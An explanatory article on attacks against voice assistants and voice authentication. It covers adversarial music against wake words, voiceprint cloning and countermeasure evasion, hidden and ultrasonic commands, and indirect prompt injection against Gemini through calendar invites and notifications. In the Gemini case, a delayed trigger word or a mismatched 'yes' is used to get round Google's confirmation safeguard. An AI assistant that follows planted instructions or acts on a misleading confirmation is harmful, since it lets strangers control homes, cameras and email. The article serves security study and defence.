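Smart speakers generally don't check who is speaking before they wake, because guests should be able to use them. Such a check might have helped, but Amazon chose to recognise particular recordings instead. Its software computes an acoustic fingerprint, a compact summary of a recording that stays nearly the same when a television plays it in a noisy room. Amazon can fingerprint its own advertisements before they are broadcast. Mike Rodehorst of Amazon told Popular Science (*An ‘acoustic fingerprint’ should keep Alexa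 from waking*) that the company fingerprints the entire advertisement and stores the result. The Ambient's *Why Cardi B didn't fire up your Alexa speaker* traces the technique to an Amazon patent of September 2014 and reports that Amazon also adds inaudible cues to its advertisements.

The first-generation Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined held 50 fingerprints, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon products. Amazon sent about 40 new ones each week. The Echo checked new sound against this short list before it uploaded anything, and Amazon's servers then checked it against a longer one. The researchers played some of the listed commercials and confirmed that the Echo recognised them. It also reported matches with commercials that were not on its list, so the method can produce false matches. Because the Echo regularly reported its matches to Amazon, the researchers warned that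 the company could use them to build a record of what people watch.

Because Amazon cannot fingerprint a talk-show joke in advance, its servers look for many devices that wake at the same moment and send similar sound, according to an Amazon post quoted by *Alexa Super Bowl Ad*. They then create a fingerprint on the spot and stop further devices from responding. Amazon estimates that this prevents 80 to 90% of devices from responding (Fortune, 2018). If a programme reached a million Echos, 100,000 to 200,000 would still respond. The servers can only compare sound that devices have already uploaded, so this method limits unwanted replies and purchases more than unwanted recordings.

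Fingerprinting protects against broadcasts that reach many homes at once, but neither kind can stop a visitor, a child or someone shouting through a window from setting off a device. Neither can stop an attacker who plays a new recording in one home, because Amazon has no stored copy and no other device is sending the same sound.

### One phrase and a room full of glasses

A public demonstration at Meta's Connect conference in September 2025 showed what can happen when many devices in one room share a wake word. The chef Jack Mancuso, wearing a pair of Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, said "Hey Meta, start Live AI" to start a mode in which the assistant converses continuously and receives video of what the wearer sees. He asked how to begin making a steak sauce, and the assistant kept answering that he had already combined the base ingredients. Lutz (2025) reported the next day, in *Mark Zuckerberg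 blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo*, that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had blamed the Wi-Fi.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave a different explanation on Instagram, reported in UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025). He said Mancuso's words, played over the venue's loudspeakers, started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Metas in the building. Meta had routed all Live AI traffic on the site to a development server to separate the demonstration from ordinary users, and the glasses overwhelmed it. The problem had not appeared in rehearsals because fewer glasses were present. Jake Steinerman, who works with outside developers for Meta, gave the same cause in a post that blogvreality (2025) reproduced.

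The explanation is plausible because it comes from people in a position to know and reflects worse on Meta than bad Wi-Fi would. But Meta has not published server logs or said how many glasses woke up. Bosworth's figure of 2,500 or 3,000 was for radios in the room, not glasses. UploadVR notes that an overloaded server doesn't explain why the assistant repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. The server may have been sending stored replies from a rehearsal, or Meta may have partly staged the demonstration.

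Bosworth called it a "demo fail, not a product fail", according to Futurism. This is fair about the server, since customers don't share a development server, but less convincing about the glasses, which accepted a command from a stranger's voice over a loudspeaker. UploadVR points out that Meta's assistant lacked the kind of voice recognition that Alexa, Google and Siri offer for sensitive commands. Even a check as modest as Apple's would have stopped most of the glasses from responding. If a thousand pairs had been in the room and the check had accepted 3.2% of strangers, 32 would have started Live AI. Matching sound across devices, as Amazon does, might also have helped, because many glasses were picking up the same words at once.

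### Music that keeps a device asleep

An attacker can also use sound to stop a detector from responding. *Adversarial Music* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2019) describes guitar-like music that prevented an Amazon Echo from detecting "Alexa". The researchers attacked the wake-word detector rather than the speech recogniser behind it because the detector has to be small enough to run on the device and Amazon updated it less often.

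They didn't have Amazon's model, but Amazon's scientists had published its general design. The researchers built their own version and trained it until it performed about as well as the real Echo. They then used a standard method for synthesising plucked strings to generate a sequence of notes, and let a computer adjust the pitch and loudness of each note so as to maximise

E[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) − α · H(x, δ) ].

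Here x is a recording, y is the correct answer (whether it contains "Alexa"), δ is the music and f is the copied detector. L measures how wrong the detector's answer is. The transformation t imitates the echoes of a room, and E is the average over many recordings and rooms. H is a penalty, weighted by α, for music that is too noticeable to a human listener. Without the simulated echoes, the music stopped working when the researchers played it through a loudspeaker.

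In a home test, the real Echo detected 92% of spoken "Alexa"s without the music and 10% with it. Li and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which reflects both missed detections and false alarms and fell from 92.5% to 11.0%. The detection rates are easier to trust, because the lower F1 score implies a high rate of false alarms, but Li and colleagues say these were uncommon.

With the attack music playing 7.7 feet from the Echo, as loud as the speaker's voice, the Echo responded to 14 of 90 calls. When real guitar music played in the same place at the same volume as a control, the Echo responded to 89 of 90, which makes the result more convincing. The attack weakened with distance and at lower volume. With the attack music at the same distance but at 40 decibels, quieter than most conversation, the Echo responded to 39 of 90 calls.

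Timing mattered even more. When the music began a second after the wake word, the Echo responded every time, because it had already detected the word. An attacker would therefore have to keep the music playing. The researchers tested only two people's voices in one home. Amazon could probably have made this tune less effective by adding it to the detector's training data. The owner could also turn off the music or press the button on top of the Echo, which works without the wake-word detector.

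## Spoken codes, voiceprints and confirmations that authorise an action

A wake word makes a device listen, which is enough for a simple request such as setting a kitchen timer. Before unlocking a door or moving money, the device needs some evidence that it should carry out the request. A smart lock can ask for a spoken PIN to test whether the speaker knows a secret. Banks that have callers say "my voice is my password" use the phrase to check who is speaking. An assistant can also ask a question such as "Do you want to open the window?" to check that the speaker agrees to the action.

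### Codes said aloud

Voice assistants commonly ask for a PIN before they unlock a door. The speech recogniser turns the reply into digits, and software compares them with the stored code. Anyone who says the right digits can unlock the door, so the protection depends on how hard the code is to guess or overhear.

Security engineers measure guessing difficulty in bits. If all codes are equally likely, the number of bits is log₂ of the number of codes, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. A random four-digit code has log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits. Someone trying one code every five seconds would find the right one in about seven hours on average, so the lock has to limit the number of tries. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) are US government rules for online identity, not front doors, but they can serve as a benchmark. The chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires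 at least four characters for a PIN that a device checks locally, recommends six, and allows no more than ten wrong attempts in a row. Ten different guesses have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a random four-digit PIN.

A lock could use a tune as its code instead. If the owner drew eight notes at random from the twelve pitches of an octave, there would be 12⁸ possible tunes, about 43,000 times as many as four-digit PINs. Few people could remember such a tune, let alone sing it accurately, and choosing easier tunes or accepting inaccurate singing would remove some of the advantage.

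| What the owner has to produce | Possible codes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Four random digits | 10⁴ = 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Eight random notes from twelve pitches | 12⁸ ≈ 430 million | 28.7 |
| The same, but in any key | 12⁷ ≈ 36 million | 25.1 |
| Eight notes in any key, moving by small steps | 5⁷ = 78,125 | 16.3 |
| The right pattern of rises, falls and repeats | 3⁷ = 2,187 | 11.1 |
| One of 1,000 well-known tunes | 1,000 | 10.0 |

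Most singers can't find a particular starting note without help, so the lock would have to accept the tune in any key. Real tunes also move mostly by small steps, so the 16.3-bit figure assumes that each note repeats the last one or moves one or two notes up or down the scale. If the lock tolerated bad singing by comparing only the rises and falls, the tune would be easier to guess than a PIN.

These figures are calculated rather than measured from what people sing, and they still assume a random choice among the remaining tunes. Someone who hums a favourite film theme has chosen from a much shorter list, and an attacker would try the famous tunes first. People choose PINs badly too, and NIST recommends that devices refuse common ones such as 123456. Blocking common tunes would be harder, because a device would have to refuse every recognisable rendition of a song such as "Happy Birthday".

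Making a spoken code longer does not protect it from eavesdroppers. A person typing a PIN can shield the keypad, but anyone nearby can hear a spoken PIN or record it on a phone. Replaying the recording works whether the code is a string of digits or a tune. NIST does not count passwords as resistant to replay, because the owner gives the same secret every time.

An eavesdropper cannot reuse a code that works only once, such as an entry from a printed list or a number from a device the owner carries. But such a code shows that the speaker has the list or the device, so an owner who has to take out a phone to read a number aloud could just as well press "unlock" on its screen.

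### How a system scores a voice

Some Android phones used to unlock when their owner said "OK Google". The phrase was public, so the only protection was the owner's voice. Google later withdrew the feature, though its assistant still uses voice recognition for less sensitive tasks, such as choosing whose calendar to read out.

Banks built telephone services on the same idea. To enrol with the British bank Halifax, a customer calls, proves their identity in the usual way and repeats "My voice is my password" several times. Halifax needs at least three strong recordings, according to its *Voice ID* page. The American broker Charles Schwab asks callers to say "At Schwab, my voice is my password", according to its *Schwab voice ID Service* page. Both companies publish the phrase on their websites because it isn't meant to be secret.

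The system computes a voiceprint from the recordings. In current systems this is usually an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, like Apple's speaker vectors for "Hey Siri". A neural network produces the list. Developers train it on recordings of thousands of people until two recordings of the same person give lists that, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction, and recordings of different people do not. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything a listener could name, such as pitch or accent.

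The system stores the embedding from enrolment, e₁. When a caller claims to be that customer, it computes a new embedding, e₂, and scores the match as s = cos(e₁, e₂). Apple's check applies the same measure to each stored vector.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and the stored one was (3, 4). A caller with (4, 3) would score (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and a caller with (4, −3) would score 0. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would accept the first caller and reject the second. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, both 5 here, makes the score depend only on their directions.

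Choosing the threshold is both a business and a technical decision. In Amazon's call-centre product, Connect Voice ID, each customer company could set it anywhere from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*.

Companies can also choose what the caller says, and the two main options are a fixed phrase and ordinary conversation. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) used both in 2017, according to Biometric Update's *Voice biometrics improving Australian Taxation Office call center service*. Its app asked for the phrase "in Australia my voice identifies me", while its call centre identified people from ordinary conversation. A fixed phrase makes the comparison easier, because both recordings contain the same speech sounds and most differences between them come from the speaker, but it also means a thief knows exactly what to record.

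Halifax describes a voice as unique, like a fingerprint, and says its system examines over 100 aspects of it. That number is not very informative, because the system reduces the aspects to a single score, and a good clone can score as high as a good recording.

Suppliers therefore added a second model, a spoofing countermeasure, that looks for signs of a recording or a synthetic voice. Amazon's gave a separate risk score from 0 to 100, which AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk* defines as the likelihood that the voice is fake. With both models in place, the system accepts a caller only if the similarity s is high enough and the risk r is low enough:

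s ≥ τ and r ≤ ρ

Here ρ is the highest risk the company will tolerate. An attacker now needs one sound that satisfies both conditions, unless they can tamper with the verifier's training so that it always accepts a particular sound.

### Getting past a voiceprint

In 2017 the reporter Dan Simmons opened an HSBC account and enrolled in the bank's voice check, which asked for account details, a date of birth and the phrase "My voice is my password". BBC (2017) reported that his non-identical twin, Joe, then got into the account over the telephone by imitating his voice, succeeding on the eighth attempt. According to the BBC's written account, Joe could see balances and recent transactions, and the service offered him a transfer between accounts, but he could not withdraw money.

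HSBC replied that twins have similar voiceprints, which is fair. A brother is a much better impostor than a stranger, and one pair of twins can't establish an error rate. The number of attempts was the more serious finding. Another researcher on the programme failed on purpose 20 times in 12 minutes, and the service kept letting them try. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

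P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 10%, eight attempts give a 57% chance. An imitator who adjusts his voice after each failure may do better than that.

Vladimiro Sassone, a security professor at the University of Southampton, told the BBC that a voice system should be able to decide after two attempts. NIST's current limits for biometric checks are looser. After five consecutive failures, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, and it must stop after 50 failures. NIST allows twice as many failures if the system also tests for fakes. Under the limits for systems without that test, Joe would still have got in, about a minute and a half later.

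By 2023, AI-generated speech could get past a bank's voice check, so an impostor no longer needed to be the customer's twin. A Vice reporter got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a free AI-generated recording of his voice, according to IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023). American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* says that The Wall Street Journal reported a similar success against a bank's voice check that year. These cases showed that the attack no longer required a laboratory, but they were demonstrations rather than measurements. A reporter who attacks his own account already knows the account details and can record as much of his own voice as he likes.

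The same year, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo reported tests of five speaker-verification systems, including Amazon Connect Voice ID, according to Kassis in IT Brew's *University of Waterloo team breaks voice authentication systems* (2023). They collected recordings of a target, used them to synthesise whatever phrase the system asked for, and processed the synthetic speech to get it past the spoofing countermeasure.

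That last step was new. Kassis and Hengartner argue that countermeasures learn to recognise fakes by superficial cues, which an attacker can identify and forge. They processed the fake speech to remove digital traces that human speech lacks, add realistic background noise and strengthen the higher frequencies. The changes were slight enough that the voice still matched the target and the words stayed intelligible. They needed neither a copy of the system nor practice attempts against it to prepare the audio.

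The University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* reports that a single four-second attack on Amazon's system worked 10% of the time, and that the rate rose to over 40% in less than thirty seconds. This is close to what the formula predicts for independent attempts, which is 41% after five and 47% after six. Against some of the less sophisticated systems, the researchers succeeded 99% of the time within six attempts. If those attempts were also independent, each had about a 54% chance of success. A limit of two attempts would then have cut the Amazon figure to around 19%, but attacks on the weakest systems would still have succeeded nearly 80% of the time.

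According to the University of Waterloo, a convincing voice clone can require as little as five minutes of recorded speech, and many people have posted that much online. Before the 2023 attack, the pair's preprint *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) reported attacks on countermeasures in a smartphone app and over a phone call. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) describes another attack on both the voice check and the countermeasure.

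### Voiceprints in 2025 and 2026

NIST's July 2025 guidelines state that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The ban appears among the rules on detecting fakes presented to a sensor, which suggests that fakes were the main concern. Those rules require such detection for faces and recommend it for irises and fingerprints. A fingerprint counts only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a security key, and users must always have a non-biometric alternative. The guidelines cover people who use US government systems over networks, so they do not bind private banks or foreign agencies.

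Two large suppliers have also left the field. Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?* gave 30 September 2025 as the retirement date for Azure's speaker recognition service. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gave 20 May 2026 as the end of support for Amazon's Connect Voice ID. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that Amazon pointed its customers to another voice-biometrics company, so its withdrawal may not be a verdict on the technology. Simon Marchand, a fraud consultant, told the same publication that Amazon had not known what it was doing with voice biometrics.

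Several banks have kept their voice identification systems. Halifax still advertises Voice ID, though not every customer can use it. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6253088*, a dispute that began in November 2025, Halifax told a customer who asked for voice recognition that he was not eligible. Santander says on its *Telephone Banking* page that Voice ID "lets your voice be your password", and Schwab still offers its phrase on its page. Bank of Ireland announced in 2024, after the reporters' tests, that it would add voice biometrics to its phone service, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*.

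Services Australia, which runs the benefits office Centrelink, also uses voiceprints to confirm callers' identities, according to the Australian Government Architecture site. The Australian Taxation Office's *Privacy notice* (23 January 2026) describes how the office handles callers' voiceprints. People who decline to enrol have to answer a series of questions on every call. Those who have enrolled can delete their voiceprint and make a new one if their voice changes with age, but a new voiceprint doesn't protect them against a cloned voice.

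Convenience explains much of this loyalty. The ATO's system had cut the average enquiry by 48 seconds and verified more than 4.8 million interactions, according to Biometric Update's *Australian Tax Office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics*. If each interaction was shortened by that much, the system saved about 64,000 hours. Callers also don't have to remember a PIN.

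Dropping a voice check can also weaken security, because the bank usually falls back on personal questions whose answers criminals can buy or guess. HSBC UK (2021) claimed that Voice ID had stopped almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year and that the rate of attempted fraud had halved. The bank was promoting its own product, and attempts may have fallen because criminals moved to other channels. The figures also predate cheap voice cloning. Still, a voice check is a real obstacle to a thief who has bought a list of names and birthdays but has no recordings of the people on it. Kassis himself considers it better than no additional security.

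Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. That is too strong if it means every attempt succeeds, since Waterloo measured a 10% success rate against Amazon, but it is about right for a bank that relies on the voice alone and lets callers keep trying. The bankers and analysts in American Banker's article mostly wanted to add checks to biometrics instead of abandoning them. In American Banker's survey of 125 executives that spring, a third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes. The question also covered fake video and other impersonation, so the survey doesn't show how many of the attacks were on voiceprints.

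The sensible policy depends on what the voice authorises. Schwab warns that higher-risk transactions may still need a PIN. Halifax says callers can make transfers and pay bills through its automated service, and assures customers that nobody else can use Voice ID on their behalf because their voice is unique. That assurance has been wrong since 2023. The same page does advise people who speak through a synthesiser not to enrol, because two machines may have the same voice.

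### Testing for a live speaker

If a bank asks for the same phrase on every call, an attacker can easily replay a recording of it. The bank could instead ask for six random digits, which an old six-digit recording would have a one-in-a-million chance of matching. The speech recogniser checks the digits, the verifier checks the voice, and a short time limit gives an attacker less time to splice the answer together from older recordings. NIST recognises the same principle in other kinds of authentication, where a fresh challenge shows when a message is old.

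A cloned voice can answer a random challenge as easily as a fixed one. According to the University of Waterloo, some systems already ask returning callers for a different phrase from the one they enrolled with, and the researchers synthesised that phrase. A fresh answer shows that the speech was produced just now, but not whether a person or a computer produced it.

Liveness checks test whether a voice comes from a living person rather than a loudspeaker. *A Continuous Liveness Detection for Voice Authentication on Smart Devices* (2021) cites earlier systems that use several bodily signs. One detects the small pop that a speaker's breath makes on a nearby microphone, which a loudspeaker would not naturally produce. Others track mouth movements, locate where in the mouth each sound originates, or check the user's heartbeat. These signs are much harder to fake than a spectrogram, but most of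 them require a suitable sensor close to the person speaking. Over a phone line, a bank's software has to find evidence of a living person in the sound alone.

VAuth, the system in *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (2017), uses an accelerometer in a wearable device to pick up the vibrations of the wearer's speech. Software compares those vibrations with the sound at the assistant's microphone and passes on a command only if they match. If the wearer is silent, a recording or voice clone played from a loudspeaker fails, however realistic it is. The researchers claim complete protection in that case. They are more cautious about loud sound played close to the wearer, which can shake the sensor, and rely on keeping the attacker at a distance.

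For most banks a second factor is more practical. After the BBC's test, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey recommended adding one, such as a PIN. If the customer types the PIN on the keypad instead of saying it, or approves the call in the bank's app, the thief has to steal something that recordings of the customer's voice don't provide. If a clone passes the voice check 40% of the time and the thief has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing the PIN, the attack succeeds on average once in 2,500 attempts.

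An attacker can get past approval in an app by sending request after request until the victim accepts one to make them stop. The victim has then proved possession of the phone without meaning to allow anything. NIST no longer allows users simply to approve a matching number on their phone, and requires them to transfer a code from one device to the other.

### A "yes" to a different question

NIST treats intent as a separate property of authentication. A check establishes intent if the person has to respond explicitly to each request. A biometric check does not always require this, since a phone's camera can capture a face while the phone's owner is reading the news. A voice assistant can ask for an explicit response by asking a question and waiting for "yes". Since "yes" doesn't specify what the user is agreeing to, the check works only if the user and the machine connect it with the same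 question.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes an attack on Gemini, Google's assistant, which is built on a large language model. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its text. When the user asks about the day's appointments, Gemini reads the invitation and may follow those instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's requests, its own earlier replies and the calendar text as one sequence, with no firm boundary between instructions and information. The long-distance telephone network had the same fault when it carried control tones and conversation on one line.

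Google had a safeguard that stopped such instructions from immediately starting an unrelated tool, such as the one that controls a smart home. The researchers got around it with a delay, an idea that Johann Rehberger had published in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*. The planted text told Gemini to wait until the user said an ordinary word, and DIGIT gives "thanks" and "great" as examples. When the user thanked the assistant for reading out the calendar, the smart home opened the windows. The safeguard failed because the action now came after a message from the user, who did not know it would authorise anything.

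The rule that made "thanks" a trigger existed only in the text of that conversation, and any voice saying the word in any tone would have set off the action. The attack used no backdoor or adversarial audio.

Nassi and colleagues also switched on a boiler, turned off lights, streamed video of a user through Zoom and extracted emails. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risks to users. They judged that the defences Google deployed could lower the risk to between very low and medium.

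Google's new defences blocked the delayed version. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes a new attempt by a researcher at SafeBreach, the security company that had taken part in the first study, using text hidden in phone notifications from apps such as WhatsApp. Every instruction of the form "open the window when the user says yes" failed. But if the planted text made Gemini output the question "Do you want to open the window?" and the user said yes, the window opened. The researcher inferred from Gemini's behaviour that the safeguard allowed an action if the user's last words were a sensible answer to Gemini's last output. Google had not disclosed this.

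If the inference is right, the safeguard checked the right relationship but used a record of the conversation that could differ from what the user had heard or understood. SafeBreach exploited that difference in two ways. In one, Gemini's request for permission was in a language the user did not understand and was followed by a harmless question in English. In the other, the request appeared only on the screen, in a form that the voice output skipped.

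| | What the user took in | What the safeguard apparently compared |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Are you there?" | "Do you want to open the window?" |
| Answer | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Meaning | I am still here | Open the window |

Voice makes this easier than typing does. Gemini automatically opens the microphone after it asks a question, and a driver will answer without looking at the screen. SafeBreach used the method to open windows and start a Zoom video stream. It also got Gemini to store a false name for the user in its long-term memory and to schedule a daily task that read out recent messages. The false memory and the scheduled task matter more than they may seem to, because they outlast the conversation and can follow the user's account to other devices. SafeBreach supports these claims with demonstration videos but no success rates, so its evidence shows that the attack was possible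 but not how reliable it was.

SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025. On 14 November Google confirmed that it had dealt with the attacks by improving its content classifier, a model that screens text for planted instructions. The classifier is useful because it can stop planted text before anyone asks a question, but it makes errors, and attackers can keep rewording their text until some gets through. SafeBreach argues that the underlying fault remains as long as one model handles both the system's instructions and outside material.

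A liveness check would have made no difference, since the right person did say "yes", and VAuth would have confirmed that. A stronger design would have ordinary software, rather than the language model, ask the user to confirm the action. The software could ask aloud, in fixed words and in the user's language, and apply the answer only to that action. It could also require the user to name the action, as in "open the window", so that a stray "yes" or "thanks" wouldn't authorise anything. Few people would put up with this for every lamp, so designers would have to keep it for doors, cameras and payments.

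## Commands hidden in songs, noise and ultrasound

The instructions that SafeBreach planted for Gemini were plain text that the user never read. An attacker can also hide a command in sound, so that the assistant receives it while people hear a song, a hiss or nothing. The attacker does not alter the model, but has to find a sound that affects the machine differently from the people in the room.

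### Speech garbled for people

Ten years ago, speech recognisers typically reduced each 20 milliseconds or so of sound to a short list of numbers, called features, that summarised its main frequencies. They ignored the rest, although people rely on some of it to understand speech. In *Cocaine Noodles* (a phrase that sounds a little like "OK Google"), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues exploited this difference with a program that reduced a spoken command to its features and built a new sound from those alone. A recogniser could still transcribe the result, but a person might take it for noise.

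Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, used this program against Google's recogniser without knowing how it worked. They submitted sounds, read the transcripts and adjusted four settings by hand until the recogniser still transcribed a command correctly but they could barely understand it. Then they played the commands to two phones three metres away, with recorded background noise, and paid online workers to transcribe the same sounds.

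| Command | Version | Phones understood | People understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | Clear | 90% | 89% |
| | Garbled | 95% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | Clear | 75% | 69% |
| | Garbled | 45% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | Clear | 90% | 87% |
| | Garbled | 40% | 94% |

The attack worked well for "OK Google" but failed for "Call 911", which people recognised better than the phones did. The researchers had thought that version unintelligible, but they already knew the words, which made it hard to judge. The people tested could replay each sound and earned a bonus for correct answers, so a victim who heard a command once would probably do worse. However, a victim would certainly have noticed the noise, because the commands reached the phones at about 88 decibels, roughly as loud as a kitchen blender, and did not work from more than 3.5 metres away.

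The same researchers built a second attack using full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. This time a computer constructed the sound from scratch, giving each speech sound about four frames where a human speaker takes perhaps a dozen. Duration had little effect on Sphinx's recognition, but it does affect how well people understand speech. The first results worked when given to Sphinx directly as files but failed through a loudspeaker, which could not reproduce them accurately. The researchers therefore had the computer play each attempt, record it, measure the error and correct for it.

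That process took 32 hours for "okay google, take a picture". Sphinx then recognised the command in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away in a quiet room. People understood such commands far less often than those from the first attack, and only one of 377 transcriptions had the right meaning. When the researchers put a command between two ordinary spoken sentences, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, so most presumably didn't recognise it as speech.

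The 32 hours produced a sound fitted to one recogniser and one loudspeaker. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues later tried to remove both restrictions in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019). But their commands still sounded like noise, and Carlini and colleagues had left open whether an attacker could make a command that sounded like music.

### A command inside a song

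An attacker who starts with a song wants to change it as little as possible while changing the transcript completely. Most attacks of this kind solve some version of the problem

minimise over d: loss(f(x + d), target) + c · size(d).

Here x is the song, d is the change to it, f is the recogniser and the target is the command. The loss measures how far the recogniser's output is from the command. The size of d is a proxy for how much a listener would notice, and c sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the change unnoticed. As with the guitar-like music that kept an Echo from waking, a computer searches in small steps. With access to the model's internal values, it can calculate which change to the waveform reduces the total fastest.

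Carlini and his colleague David Wagner applied the idea to DeepSpeech, another open-source recogniser. The Register's *Audio tweaked just 0.1% to fool speech recognition engines* (2018) reports that their altered waveforms were 99.9% identical to the originals and that the attack succeeded every time. They could make DeepSpeech transcribe a recording of the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* as the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. But the attack worked only if they gave the recogniser the file directly.

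In *CommanderSong*, Yuan and colleagues (2018) attacked Kaldi, an open-source toolkit, and also tested their songs through loudspeakers. They set a fixed limit on how far d could move the waveform at any instant, instead of penalizing its size. They designed d to make Kaldi's neural network find the same sequence of small speech units in the song, frame by frame, as it would in the spoken command.

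The researchers hid 12 commands, such as "Echo open the front door", in 26 songs. When given the songs as audio files, Kaldi transcribed every word of the commands. The added sound had about 1.4% to 4% of the song's power (converted from decibels). In a survey of 204 people, 15% to 28% noticed something abnormal, depending on the type of music, but nobody identified any word of a command.

The results were more mixed over the air. Yuan and colleagues knew of no commercial device that ran Kaldi, so they recorded the songs on an iPhone 1.5 metres from the loudspeaker and passed the recordings to Kaldi. For two commands and three loudspeakers, the success rate ranged from 60% to 96%. In the file tests, they had defined success as the share of words transcribed correctly. If they scored the over-the-air tests the same way, the rates overstate the attack's success. The command with the 60% rate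 told the phone to call a nine-digit number, and under that scoring only about seven of its twelve words would have been right, too few to place the intended call.

The songs also needed much larger changes for the commands to work when played through a loudspeaker in a room. The researchers added random noise n during the search, so the computer had to find a change d for which f(x + d + n) still gave the command. *CommanderSong* describes the resulting change as slightly bigger, but by its measurements the added sound had around 70% of the song's power. About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in these versions. Most of those who heard noise blamed the loudspeaker or compared it to a radio, and only about 2% of all listeners blamed the song. Again, nobody identified a word. The over-the-air attack therefore depended on listeners misinterpreting what they heard, since the added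 sound was no longer quiet enough for most people to miss, as it had been in the file version.

The song does more than hide the command. When the researchers started the search from silence instead of a song, the result sounded much like the spoken command. Kaldi did not recognise the sound added to a song when they played it alone. Apparently, parts of the music combine with the added sound to form the speech units.

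Some of the songs also worked on a recogniser that the researchers had no copy of. Services from iFLYTEK, a large Chinese speech company, transcribed "open the door" and "good night" every time. iFLYTEK's online service transcribed "airplane mode on" 66% of the time, but its phone keyboard never did. The keyboard also typed "open the door" when the researchers played the song from YouTube half a metre away or broadcast it to a nearby radio. The keyboard only takes dictation, so it would not have carried out the command, but the test showed that a hidden command could still be recognised after distribution through YouTube or radio. None of the songs worked on DeepSpeech.

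### Speech that forms inside the microphone

People cannot hear sounds above about 20,000 hertz, and a speech recogniser should never receive them, because devices filter out those frequencies before digitising the signal. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) got around the filter by sending ultrasound that the microphone itself would turn into speech.

They used amplitude modulation, the method behind AM radio. The command m(t) varies the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, with frequency f:

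s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft).

A perfect microphone would produce a voltage proportional to s. A real one also adds a small amount of its square:

output = A·s + B·s².

Because cos²θ = ½(1 + cos 2θ), the squared part is

B·s² = (B/2)·(1 + m)² + (B/2)·(1 + m)²·cos(4πft).

The last term consists of frequencies around 2f, and A·s consists of frequencies around f. Both are ultrasonic, so the device's filter removes them. What remains is

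B/2 + B·m(t) + (B/2)·m(t)².

The first term is a constant, which carries no sound. The second is a copy of the command at its original, audible frequencies, although nobody in the room heard it. The third is distortion. If m(t) never exceeds 0.1, the distortion is at most a twentieth as strong as the copy, but the copy is then faint.

For example, modulating a 25,000 hertz carrier with a 2,000 hertz tone produces sound at 23,000, 25,000 and 27,000 hertz. Squaring that signal produces the differences between those frequencies, including 2,000 hertz. In a bench test with a 20,000 hertz carrier, Zhang and colleagues found the 2,000 hertz tone in the output of both a headphone microphone and the type of microphone used in phones. The filter could not prevent this because it came after the component that created the tone.

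The researchers tried the attack on 16 device models with seven speech systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. They made an iPhone start a FaceTime call, which could let an attacker listen in, and a phone switch to airplane mode. They also made an Echo play music and changed the navigation in an Audi. Each action worked on at least one system, but not necessarily on all of them. An attacker had to get past Siri's speaker check, but the assistants generally accepted commands in any voice after the wake word.

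Distance was the main limit. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) describes a similar attack developed in parallel at Princeton. That attack succeeded every time on an Android phone at three metres and 80% of the time on an Echo at two metres. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports that Roy and colleagues later reached 7.6 metres with an array of ultrasonic loudspeakers drawing 6 watts. More power extends the range only so far, because air and loudspeakers also distort strong ultrasound, and ultrasonic sources can combine to produce audible sound that reveals the attack.

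The attacker also has to bring a suitable loudspeaker close to the victim. A command hidden in a song can reach many homes through a video site, but ordinary recordings and home loudspeakers are made for audible sound and would mostly lose an ultrasonic carrier. All these distances come from devices at least seven years old, so they are a poor guide to the range against a current phone.

Adversarial audio relies on the recogniser making a mistake, whereas DolphinAttack gives it something close to normal speech, which it transcribes correctly. A more accurate recogniser would therefore, if anything, be easier to attack. DolphinAttack also works on models the attacker hasn't tampered with, unlike an ultrasonic trigger planted during training.

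### Hijacking an audio language model

The older attacks all tried to put a short command into a recogniser, as if someone in the room had spoken it. Audio language models also take recordings that users want summarised or translated, and some products let the models search the web or send email. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a recording and wait for someone to ask a model about it, without needing a loudspeaker near the victim.

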